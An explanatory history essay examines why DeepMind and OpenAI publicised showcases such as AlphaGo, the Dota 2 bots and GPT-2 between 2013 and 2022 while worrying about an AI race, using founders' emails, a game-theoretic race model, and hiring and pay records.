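# Why AI labs publicized what their systems could do while worrying about a race, 2013–2022

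## What did the labs show the public between 2013 and 2022?

DeepMind and OpenAI are artificial intelligence companies that became famous through demonstrations. Between 2013 and 2022, mostly before either had much to sell, they showed their systems to Go champions, professional video-game players, structural biologists, journalists and eventually anyone with a web browser. A capability showcase is a public event or announcement, other than a scientific paper, meant to show what an AI system can do.

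Some of the people running these labs also thought the technology could be very dangerous. They were aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some of them worried about racing, in which developers rush or take less care because they fear a rival will get there first. Publicity about fast progress seems likely to start a race or speed one up, which raises the question of what the labs thought they were gaining from it.

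Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014, about a month after DeepMind's first well-known result. DeepMind then had a rich parent company to pay for its research, but had to keep convincing Google that the research was worth funding.

OpenAI was founded later, partly in reaction to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015, with co-founders including Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. A draft of the launch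 text described it as "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns".

That did not last. OpenAI's leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, according to the company's timeline *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and left the nonprofit in control.

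### The showcases and the methods behind them

Most of the game-playing systems relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself so that actions leading to high scores become more likely. In an Atari game, this score is the one the game already displays on the screen.

In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. Sutskever was very taken with this. In a June 2017 update to Musk, which OpenAI later published, he wrote that self-play gives "something out of nothing", since a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy. But self-play takes a great deal of compute. He reported that every experiment on even the small one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 was already using more than a thousand processor cores. He expected the full five-a-side game to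 need experiments at least ten times larger.

Language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, learn to predict the next word (or piece of a word) across an enormous quantity of text. They write by making that prediction over and over.

| Date | System | What it did | Who saw it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Atari player (DeepMind) | Learned seven Atari games from the screen image and the score | Researchers, through a paper and a conference workshop |
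| March 2016 and May 2017 | AlphaGo (DeepMind) | Beat the Go champions Lee Sedol, 4–1, and Ke Jie, 3–0 | A worldwide audience, through exhibition matches in Seoul and Wuzhen |
| August 2017 to April 2019 | Dota 2 bots (OpenAI) | Beat a leading professional one against one, lost two five-a-side matches in 2018, then beat the world champions 2–0 | Crowds at the game's annual championship, then at OpenAI's own event, with live streams |
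| January 2019 | AlphaStar (DeepMind) | Beat two StarCraft II professionals 5–0 each, then lost a live game to one of them | Game fans, through a stream that mixed recorded games with the live one |
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Continued a written prompt with paragraphs of plausible prose | Journalists and general readers, through sample texts and a staged release, smaller versions first |
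| October 2019 | Rubik's cube hand (OpenAI) | Turned a scrambled cube to its solution with one robotic hand | Online viewers, through video and a paper |
| May and June 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Did many language tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt | Researchers, through a paper; then invited developers, through online access |
| November 2020 | AlphaFold at CASP14 (DeepMind) | Predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them | Biologists, through a blind assessment that outside scientists ran |
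| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | Made and edited images from written descriptions | The public, through sample images; selected users, through a waiting list |

The labs' demonstrations changed a good deal over these years. Up to early 2019, the typical one was an exhibition match, a public game against human players under conditions that the lab set or helped to set. Audiences mostly relied on commentators to tell them how good the play was. With GPT-2 and DALL-E 2, people could judge the output for themselves. By GPT-3, the demonstration more or less consisted of letting people use the system. CASP14 was an exception because DeepMind controlled neither the questions nor the marking. In CASP, a contest held every two years, the organisers give entrants the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and the entrants predict the shapes.

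The table also skews toward success because it lists what the labs chose to show. In his June 2017 update, Sutskever admitted that "we're not where we want to be" on another project, learning new games quickly, and the table has no row for it.

### Deep Blue as a precedent

IBM had done much the same thing twenty years earlier. In May 1997 its chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ over six games in New York. Kasparov had won their first match the year before. Deep Blue used little machine learning. It searched about 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that IBM's engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters.

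IBM's business was selling computers and services to companies, not selling chess computers. For over a week, the chess match put its name in newspapers and on television around the world, in a story about a machine out-thinking a genius. IBM probably could not have bought that kind of publicity through advertising.

Kasparov suspected that people had helped Deep Blue during the match and asked for a rematch. IBM declined and retired the machine. More games would have been scientifically useful, since the match had only six, but IBM had already won and a rematch could only have hurt its publicity. Similarly, DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the Ke Jie match, and OpenAI stopped competing at Dota 2 after beating the world champions, though it first let the public play against the bots online for a few days.

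The innocent explanation for all three retirements is that engineers finish a project and want to do something else. A company's conduct after winning is consistent with either explanation, so we can't tell from that alone why it played.

### Five possible motives

The candidates are hiring, money, prestige, mission and warning.

Striking results advertised a lab to the few people who could build these systems. They might also attract money from donors, investors, customers or a parent company. Prestige is harder to separate from these motives, since people usually want it for the sake of something else. A lab that scientists admire can hire and raise funds more easily, so prestige is a separate explanation only where the lab's leaders wanted admiration for its own sake or wanted to be seen ahead of a rival.

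Mission here means the lab's own account of its purpose. A showcase can serve that purpose by forcing a team to make its methods work against a hard opponent by a fixed date, or by winning sympathy for the lab's aims. When Musk commented on the draft launch post in November 2015, he wanted it to appeal more to the general public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed". Finally, a warning is a demonstration meant to make people take the technology seriously in time to prepare for it.

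A lab that wanted to warn people would probably dwell on what could go wrong and seek out officials, while a lab that wanted customers would probably open a waiting list. But one announcement can serve both purposes, and the people behind it may not have agreed on which they intended.

### What counts as evidence of a motive

The founders' messages to each other at the time deserve the most weight, followed by their public statements at the time, and then by what they remembered years later.

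The funding figure in OpenAI's launch announcement shows why private messages come first as evidence of motive. The announcement said that backers had committed $1 billion, but not why that figure was chosen. Three weeks earlier, in a message included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He added that the commitment was real and that he would cover whatever others did not, but he chose the number for how it would sound. Ortutay (2026), in *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*, puts his actual investment over the first years at $38 million.

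Sutskever's updates were private, but they weren't necessarily candid. He was writing to Musk, OpenAI's main funder, who put his own share of the cash contributions at 70%, according to Brockman's notes from November 2017, which OpenAI has since published. The updates were also very optimistic. In June 2017 Sutskever promised that within six months OpenAI's robotic hand would manage at least one of three tasks, including solving a Rubik's cube one-handed. OpenAI demonstrated the cube solve 28 months later. In July he promised that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a system, by the end of August. Researchers were still struggling with them years later. In the same letter he asked for a cluster of 5,000 graphics chips in place of 600. He may have believed every word, but asking for money also gave him a reason to sound optimistic.

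Recollections have a different problem, because present disputes influence them. At the trial in 2026, Ortutay reported, Altman testified that he and his co-founders had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI. His opponent in court was Musk, and Musk's attempts to gain control of OpenAI were a large part of the defence. In the May 2015 email, the aim was to get ahead of Google. The two reasons are compatible, and Altman wrote in June 2015 that a "distributed version of the future" seemed safest. But after eleven years and a lawsuit, the emphasis had shifted from Google to preventing control by one person.

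### *Musk v. Altman* as a source

Most of the private record on OpenAI is public because Musk, who had left its board in February 2018, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit purpose for which he had given money. Emails came out in the court filings, and OpenAI published more of them to answer him. DeepMind was not a party, so the case did not expose its internal correspondence to the same extent. The record is much better for OpenAI than for DeepMind, and a reader could easily mistake the lack of DeepMind emails for evidence of purer motives.

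Musk and OpenAI both quoted selectively. Musk's lawyers told the court he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the fuller call notes, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he asks how to move from a nonprofit to something essentially philanthropic that "is B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning a company with shareholders, which changes the sense considerably. OpenAI's own longer extract from Brockman's journal for 6 November 2017 also has an omission marked in the middle.

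Other passages are redacted. In July 2017 Brockman wrote to Shivon Zilis, who acted as go-between with Musk, about how the two men planned to announce the Dota result. The text after that is redacted, and it could be the reason for the plan or something unrelated, such as a phone number.

The trial did not settle which side had read the papers correctly. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the limit as three years. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about timing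 on their verdict form and did not rule on the allegations. No court has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise.

Parts of the case are unresolved. Musk said at once that he would appeal, but he had not filed a notice of appeal by 10 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that covers events up to that date. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were continuing, and the judge had appointed a mediator in July. More documents may still become public.

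### Motives and consequences

Even with a complete archive, it would be easy to mistake the result of a demonstration for the motive behind it. On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's bot won its one-against-one Dota match. That night Musk wrote to the other founders that it was time for OpenAI's next step: "This is the triggering event." Six weeks of negotiation over a for-profit company followed. The win clearly led to those negotiations, but there is little evidence that anyone staged the match for that purpose. OpenAI published Brockman's account of a meeting with Musk four weeks before the match, at which they discussed both how to announce the Dota result and whether a nonprofit was still the right structure. Brockman listed the two subjects separately and did not connect them in the legible part of the message.

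## Why would a public demonstration make a race worse, and who at the labs thought so?

The Dota win spurred OpenAI's founders into action, and the worry about racing is that a public demonstration does the same to competitors. It shows them that something is possible, roughly how far ahead the leader is, and which method the leader used. They then hurry to catch up, and some take less care so they can move faster.

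The early steps are plausible, and there is some direct evidence for the one about method. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI had "a credible path" on the software side, namely self-play, and that Dota and AlphaGo had validated it (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). AlphaGo was DeepMind's system, so OpenAI's leaders were using a rival's demonstration to help decide where to put their own effort.

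It is less obvious that a lab in a hurry would become careless. A lab that wants to go faster can hire more people or buy more computers and leave its safety work alone. And a carelessly built Dota bot was not going to hurt anyone. People were worried about much later systems, so an early demonstration would mostly do harm indirectly, by attracting competitors and money that would still be there when the systems became dangerous.

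### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expressed the worry as a small game-theoretic model. It came out two months before DeepMind's Atari paper.

In this model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety.

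A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

In a hypothetical race, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that could fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The stronger team has a capability of 1.2 and the weaker has 1.0.

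In the first case, each team knows only its own capability, and in equilibrium it gives up half of that capability for safety. The stronger team has a capability of 1.2. Because its rival is also giving up half, the stronger team sees the rival's score as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it chooses a safety level of s, its chance of winning is 1.2 − s and its expected payoff is s × (1.2 − s), which is highest when s is 0.6. Cutting safety to 0.5 would raise its chance of winning from 60% to 70%, but its payoff would fall from 0.36 to 0.35 because a win would more often end in disaster. So it stays at 0.6, wins, and causes a disaster with a probability of 40%.

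If both teams can see both capabilities, the weaker team knows that it would win by taking a bit less care. With an enmity of 1, it has nothing to lose by trying, since the leader's success is worth nothing to it. The leader cuts its own safety to stay in front, and this goes on until the weaker team has no precautions left to drop. The weaker team then scores 1.0, and the leader can keep a safety level of at most 0.2, the size of its lead, which makes the chance of disaster 80%.

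When the teams are far apart, the same knowledge makes the race safer:

| Capabilities | What each team knows | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | Its own capability | 0.6 | 40% |
| 1.2 and 1.0 | Both capabilities | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | Its own capability | 0.8 | 20% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | Both capabilities | 1 | 0% |

With these settings, openness raises the chance of disaster whenever the weaker team is more than half as capable as the stronger one, which is true of half the possible pairings. Averaged over all pairings, the chance of disaster is about 33% when teams know only their own capability and about 42% when they know both teams' capabilities. The harm in close races outweighs the benefit in the others because safety can't go above 1, so beyond a certain point a bigger lead adds no safety.

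In a third case, teams don't even know their own capability, and both take full precautions and the risk is zero. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this case. People knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

A successful demonstration reduces that ignorance, including at the lab that stages it. In April 2018 Zilis told Musk that the sharp improvement in the Dota bots was apparently making people inside OpenAI worry that AGI was closer than they had thought.

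### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The danger from openness depends partly on enmity. Suppose that enmity, e, is 0.5 and that capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, so that skimping on safety makes a big difference to who wins. Openness then lowers the average risk from about 78%, when teams know only their own capability, to a still terrible 67%, when they also know each other's.

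The model also fixes each team's capability and the number of teams in advance. A real demonstration can teach rivals a method, persuade investors to back them, or bring in a company that wasn't competing. Armstrong and colleagues consider extra teams separately, and find that each one raises the risk when capabilities are public. So the model probably makes demonstrations look safer than they are by leaving these effects out.

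Another assumption has the opposite effect. In the model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, which is not usually true of research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to include luck by adding "decisiveness", a measure of how strongly a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. When decisiveness is very high, the original result holds. When it is low, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because cutting corners improves a team's chances so little that even evenly matched rivals rarely do it. In the example they plot, which assumes high enmity, the switch occurs at a decisiveness of about 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a team about a 65% chance of winning.

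They illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, when the United States was close behind. The Americans reordered their priorities and had a satellite up four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not respond with programmes of their own. But secrecy did not calm the missile race. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without showing the missiles, and American planners, believing they were far behind, built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

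These examples were picked to fit the model, one for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, so they don't test it. They also concern states rather than companies. Sputnik is good evidence that a public demonstration can make a rival hurry, but much weaker evidence that the rival became careless.

A large, visible lead may not be reassuring either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, a moderately hostile state that has fallen behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, a wider gap increases the risk when hostility is high.

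Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging whether a race is decisive by how confident the competitors are about rapid progress. On that measure, OpenAI's chief scientist, Sutskever, gave two different impressions of AI. In February 2016 he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas", which implies a slow search that depends heavily on luck. By July 2017 he was writing that, given enough hardware, researchers would find the right algorithms, and that in as little as four years there could be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He was asking for more chips in that letter, so his forecast should be discounted somewhat. But anyone who believed the forecast should have been more worried about telling rivals how well things were going.

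### Who held the worry

Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI, because of the court case discussed earlier. Much of it dates from one day, 31 January 2018.

That afternoon Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to run AI at Musk's company Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, far more than anyone else. Musk forwarded the count to OpenAI's leaders and told them they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

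Brockman replied late that evening. He agreed that OpenAI had to change course and grow, but wrote that while it wanted to build safe AGI, it would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race" to get there. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He thought it would be better for a rival to win than for everyone to be killed, and called this a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan that it was better to live under communism than to die in a nuclear war.

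This was a surprising thing for Brockman to write to a funder who had just complained about losing. But he put it under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's "biggest tool", and said OpenAI needed to "communicate" this outlook. He seems to have believed it and also thought it would help OpenAI compete.

The same email lists public demonstrations, alongside algorithms and safety, as part of the OpenAI software team's work over the next three years. Brockman also judged OpenAI by its demonstrations. He counted two major ones anywhere in the past five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero (a successor to AlphaGo) and OpenAI's one-against-one Dota bot, and concluded that "we benchmark well on this axis". Nothing in the legible text suggests he thought demonstrations might worsen the race he was refusing to join.

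Karpathy came closer to that thought an hour later, in an email to Musk alone. He didn't think OpenAI could raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. If it couldn't compete but kept doing research in the open, he wrote, it might be making things worse and helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and run it on a far larger scale.

This had arguably begun to happen. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to get its results on simulated figures running through obstacle courses. He listed this as good news because it showed that OpenAI's work was influential, but by Karpathy's reasoning OpenAI had helped a richer competitor and got nothing in return.

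Karpathy was writing about published research, though, and a demonstration can reveal less than a paper. A video of a robot hand, for example, doesn't contain the training code. He was also worried about Google gaining ground rather than about anyone cutting back on safety, and his preferred remedy was to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would fund OpenAI's effort to compete.

The worry became official policy ten weeks later, in April 2018, when OpenAI published its Charter. OpenAI said it feared late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. When Altman sent Musk the draft,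 Musk replied "Sounds fine".

On paper, OpenAI's promise in its Charter to help a value-aligned rival that was ahead addresses the problem in the model, because a leader has no reason to cut safety if the team close behind is helping it. But the promise left OpenAI to judge which rivals were value-aligned, and it applied only to the late stage, so it didn't cover a game-playing bot in 2018. The Charter also committed OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the ground that policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. A reader at Google could reasonably have taken that to mean OpenAI would keep racing for now.

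OpenAI repeated the idea in March 2019. In its draft announcement of the capped-profit company, it said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not repeat the pledge and says only that OpenAI may at times need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise to step aside, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

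The fullest treatment from inside a lab was *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, published in July 2019, three months after OpenAI's bots beat the Dota 2 world champions. It argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like. Each company gains by going a little faster, but the others speed up too, and they end up in much the same order with more dangerous systems. Drug companies also race to market, the paper noted, but regulation and liability, both much weaker for AI, stop them from cutting safety too far.

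Their argument assumes an advantage in being first, and they acknowledged that companies which enter a market later often do better. They also thought AI companies might compete indefinitely to stay ahead, with no finishing line. And they warned that treating companies as purely profit-driven could be self-fulfilling. That warning matters for publicity because, on their account, a company can cut corners merely because it expects its rivals to be fast and careless, even if it doesn't know what they are doing, and it forms that expectation partly from public demonstrations.

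The first condition that Askell and colleagues list for avoiding this outcome is trust between developers. OpenAI's leaders had little of it. Technology companies set up the Partnership on AI to cooperate on responsible practice, but Brockman said in his January 2018 email that Hassabis had originally created it "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

### Musk on DeepMind

Musk had publicly warned about AI for years, but his private emails from February 2016 are mostly about losing to competitors. On 19 February he told OpenAI's leaders that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and he wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency". He also said it needed to achieve something significant within six to nine months "to show that we are for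 real".

Three days later Musk was more emotional. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote, adding that it would be "really bad news" if they won, because of their "one mind to rule the world philosophy". DeepMind had announced in late January that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player. Musk's emails don't mention the announcement, so we can't conclude that it caused his alarm. But he did say that DeepMind was "obviously making major progress", and in response he wanted a result that OpenAI could show.

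Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* attributes to Musk the fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In the September 2017 email it draws on, Brockman and Sutskever say they share the concern.

Nobody proposes cutting safety in these messages, but the views in them are very close to the maximum enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. People who think this way can sincerely dread a race and still feel obliged to compete in it, even when they expect to lose. On 1 February 2018, the day after Brockman's email, Musk wrote that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google, and that even then the probability of being a counterweight was small but not zero.

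## How much did hiring matter?

When Brockman asked how much OpenAI should offer the researchers it wanted, Musk told him to go higher. He wrote that OpenAI had to get the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind". In the same email, he complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

Deep-learning researchers were scarce. The method, which trains large networks of simple connected units on a great deal of data, had been unfashionable for years, so few people had done a doctorate in it. Then in 2012 Ilya Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, used such a network to win an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and several of the world's richest companies wanted the method at once. These companies could buy more computers fairly quickly, but training a researcher takes years. In March 2013 Google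 bought the three researchers' company, which had no products and no other staff. Facebook hired the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun to start a lab that December, and Google bought DeepMind the month after.

The severity of the shortage depends on which researchers one counts. When Altman first proposed the lab to Musk in May 2015, he talked about hiring many of "the top ~50". Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, reported an estimate by Element AI, a Canadian lab, that 22,000 people worldwide could do serious AI research, about twice as many as a year earlier. The difference matters because the top 50 mostly knew each other's work already, while many of the 22,000 would have known a lab mainly by its reputation.

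A researcher thinking of leaving Google for a new lab worries that the lab might run out of money, that its work might fail, or that nobody might hear about it. Publicity helps with all of these. It may also let the lab pay less, if people will accept a lower salary to work somewhere they admire.

### The launch announcement

Before OpenAI existed, its founders discussed publicity as a way to recruit. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that his public support would probably be "really helpful for recruiting", even if Musk couldn't spend time on the project. On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch post and said it mostly had to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk, who wanted the public to root for OpenAI, suggested one version for general readers and a longer, more technical one for recruits.

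Musk proposed the $1 billion funding figure in the same reply, probably partly to reassure recruits. Anyone giving up Google stock would want to know that the new lab could still pay its staff in five years. OpenAI's nonprofit received about $130 million in contributions from 2016 to 2019, or about 13% of the announced sum, according to the yearly totals from its tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. People who joined in 2016 could not have known this.

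Three days before the launch, Musk put it more bluntly to Altman: "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." He added that he wasn't sure Brockman "totally gets that". This was a bit unfair, since Brockman had said much the same thing 16 days earlier. In his draft of the opening, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and hoped that the goal and structure would matter more to the best people in the field. Altman kept that passage in his own version.

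These emails, all in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, clearly show that the founders used publicity to hire. But OpenAI had no system to show in December 2015, so it would be a further inference that they later staged demonstrations for the same reason.

DeepMind seems to have responded before the announcement was out. On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman wrote that he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day. He said its people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the field's main conference. He didn't say who had told him, and his email is the only evidence for the plan. But he believed it enough to propose raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and Musk offered to phone anyone who was wavering. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary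 by $100,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers.

### What researchers cost

By February 2016 OpenAI was making its first full-time offers since the launch, and Brockman wrote to Musk for guidance. His email of 21 February included what he knew about the competition:

| Researcher | Employer | Annual pay or offer |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | DeepMind | Offer of $250,000, which he thought he could easily negotiate up to $300,000 |
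| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook's AI lab | Verbal offer of about $1.25 million |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
| Unnamed recruits | Apple | $550,000 in cash, presumably with stock on top |
| New recruits | OpenAI | $175,000 in salary and a $125,000 bonus that depended on performance |

OpenAI's standard offer, $300,000 with the full bonus, was therefore about what Schulman thought he could get from DeepMind, but far below what Facebook and Google were paying. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the size of the pay cut. Even OpenAI's interns were getting less than Google's, $9,000 a month instead of about $11,000, and Brockman thought OpenAI might have lost a candidate because of this.

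New recruits could take their bonus as a share in the start-ups that Y Combinator, Altman's firm, was backing. Brockman expected that nobody could sell the stock for eight years, and he discounted its value by 20% for each year, so stock that would eventually be worth about $750,000 counted as $125,000 at the time of the offer. He noted that the larger figure "sounds a lot more impressive", but conceded that the stock was hard to value.

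OpenAI paid its most famous recruits much more than the standard offer. It paid Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016, according to ProPublica. Goodfellow, whom it hired that March, got $808,243 for the rest of 2016, more than Google had been paying him for a full year. Both figures include signing bonuses, Metz reported. OpenAI spent $7.06 million on pay and benefits that year, according to its annual tax return, *Form 990*, so 38% of it went to these two men. Sutskever said that he and others had still turned down offers several times larger.

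It is therefore only partly true that OpenAI got its researchers cheaply, and any discount it got shrank. Schulman earned $275,000 in 2016, the founding team's salary, and $718,728 in 2017. Zaremba earned $508,584 in 2017, which was less than half of Facebook's verbal offer but still a lot by most people's standards. Money also didn't always keep people. Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months, Karpathy left for Tesla, and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel left with two others to start a company.

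A lab could also buy publicity by hiring. Chris Nicholson, who ran an AI start-up called Skymind, told Metz that a company hiring a star is also hiring everyone the star attracts and paying for the publicity that follows. On this view, some of Sutskever's $1.9 million was a marketing expense. Publicity and hiring can cause each other, so it is hard to tell how much either one contributed.

### Would researchers take less money to publish?

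The idea that scientists accept lower pay in exchange for recognition is older than the deep-learning boom. Economists found some evidence for it by comparing job offers that postdoctoral biologists had received at the same time. Offers that gave more freedom to do science tended to come with lower pay.

The comparison has to be between offers to the same person. Suppose a strong candidate can choose between $120,000 at a firm that forbids publishing and $100,000 at one that allows it, while a weaker candidate's only offer is $80,000 at a firm that forbids it. The average offer is $100,000 with or without publishing, so publishing seems to cost nothing, but the strong candidate would have to give up $20,000 for it. In the actual study, too, the trade-off appeared only when the economists compared each researcher's offers with one another.

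Researchers vary a lot in how much they care about publishing. *The Price of Silence* used a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists to estimate how much extra pay they would want for an industry job that restricted it. Some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who valued it mainly for getting their next job wanted less than those who valued it for advancing knowledge, presumably because money is a better substitute for a career benefit. More capable and better-trained scientists wanted more. If AI researchers were similar, a lab that restricted publishing would have had to pay the most extra to the people it most wanted to hire.

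The survey covered biologists, not machine-learning researchers, and respondents didn't have to act on their answers. But Apple's experience suggests that something similar happened in AI. Apple had traditionally kept its research secret. In his February 2016 email, Brockman described the company as "a bit desperate" and doubted that anyone good was accepting its offers, although the cash in them alone was nearly twice OpenAI's standard package. That November, LeCun said that Apple's secrecy could hurt its hiring, according to Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*. Neither man was neutral, since both were competing with Apple for staff.

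But Apple seems to have agreed with them. In October 2016 it hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to direct its AI research. That December he showed an audience at NIPS a slide reading "Can we publish? Yes." (domain-b, *Apple to start publishing its AI research*, 2016). He said the aim was to attract and keep talent (SiliconANGLE, *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research*, 2016). Apple's first AI paper came out the same month.

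Apple had trouble hiring AI researchers even though it was one of the best-known companies in the world, was very good at staging product launches, and offered plenty of money. Researchers apparently cared more about publishing than about working somewhere famous. Sutskever had written in January 2016 that sharing everything was the right strategy for OpenAI in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Labs could share their research without staging a demonstration like a Go match. But Apple hadn't staged any great demonstration of AI research, so its troubles don't prove that one would have failed to attract people.

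### A result that talent would notice

The best evidence connecting hiring to OpenAI's results, rather than its announcements, is Musk's request of 19 February 2016 for a significant result within nine months. He wanted something that would make "key talent around the world" pay attention, though he wasn't asking for a "whopper breakthrough". He had just told OpenAI's leaders to do whatever it took to hire the best people without lowering their standards.

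Musk wanted a result partly because it would help with hiring. He didn't say it had to entertain the public, and "key talent" would have noticed a very good paper. Sutskever seems to have understood him that way. He replied that OpenAI could manage a "conventionally significant result" in the time available, simply because its people were very good, but that a result that changed the field would take longer. This sounds like a distinction researchers make between papers, and neither man mentioned a match or an audience.

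OpenAI's first big match came in August 2017, 18 months after that exchange. It had already employed 52 people during 2016, according to Metz, some of whom had experience at Google and Facebook. It recruited them with money, a mission, personal contact and the launch announcement. OpenAI therefore didn't need a showcase to get started, though few other new labs could have copied its approach, since few had Musk as a backer or a billion-dollar pledge to announce.

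### What a match could add

A televised match probably did very little to recruit the top 50 researchers, who read each other's papers and met at the same conferences. DeepMind apparently knew enough about OpenAI to plan counteroffers before the public knew that OpenAI existed. Six weeks before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, DeepMind published a paper showing that the system could beat a professional. The match showed that it could also beat one of the best players alive. That surprised many of these researchers, but anyone who wanted to work on such systems already had a good reason to apply.

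A match makes more sense as a way to reach everybody else. On the evening of the launch, Musk advised OpenAI's founders to look closely at people who hadn't finished a degree but were "obviously brilliant", and to hire them before they had a breakthrough. A talented 20-year-old or a physicist bored with physics might not read a paper on reinforcement learning, but might well watch a computer play Dota. The same is true of the software engineers a lab needs to keep thousands of processors working on one experiment, many of whom had no reason to go to NIPS. In the July 2017 letter that OpenAI has published, Sutskever wanted to grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020, which meant hiring beyond the people he already knew.

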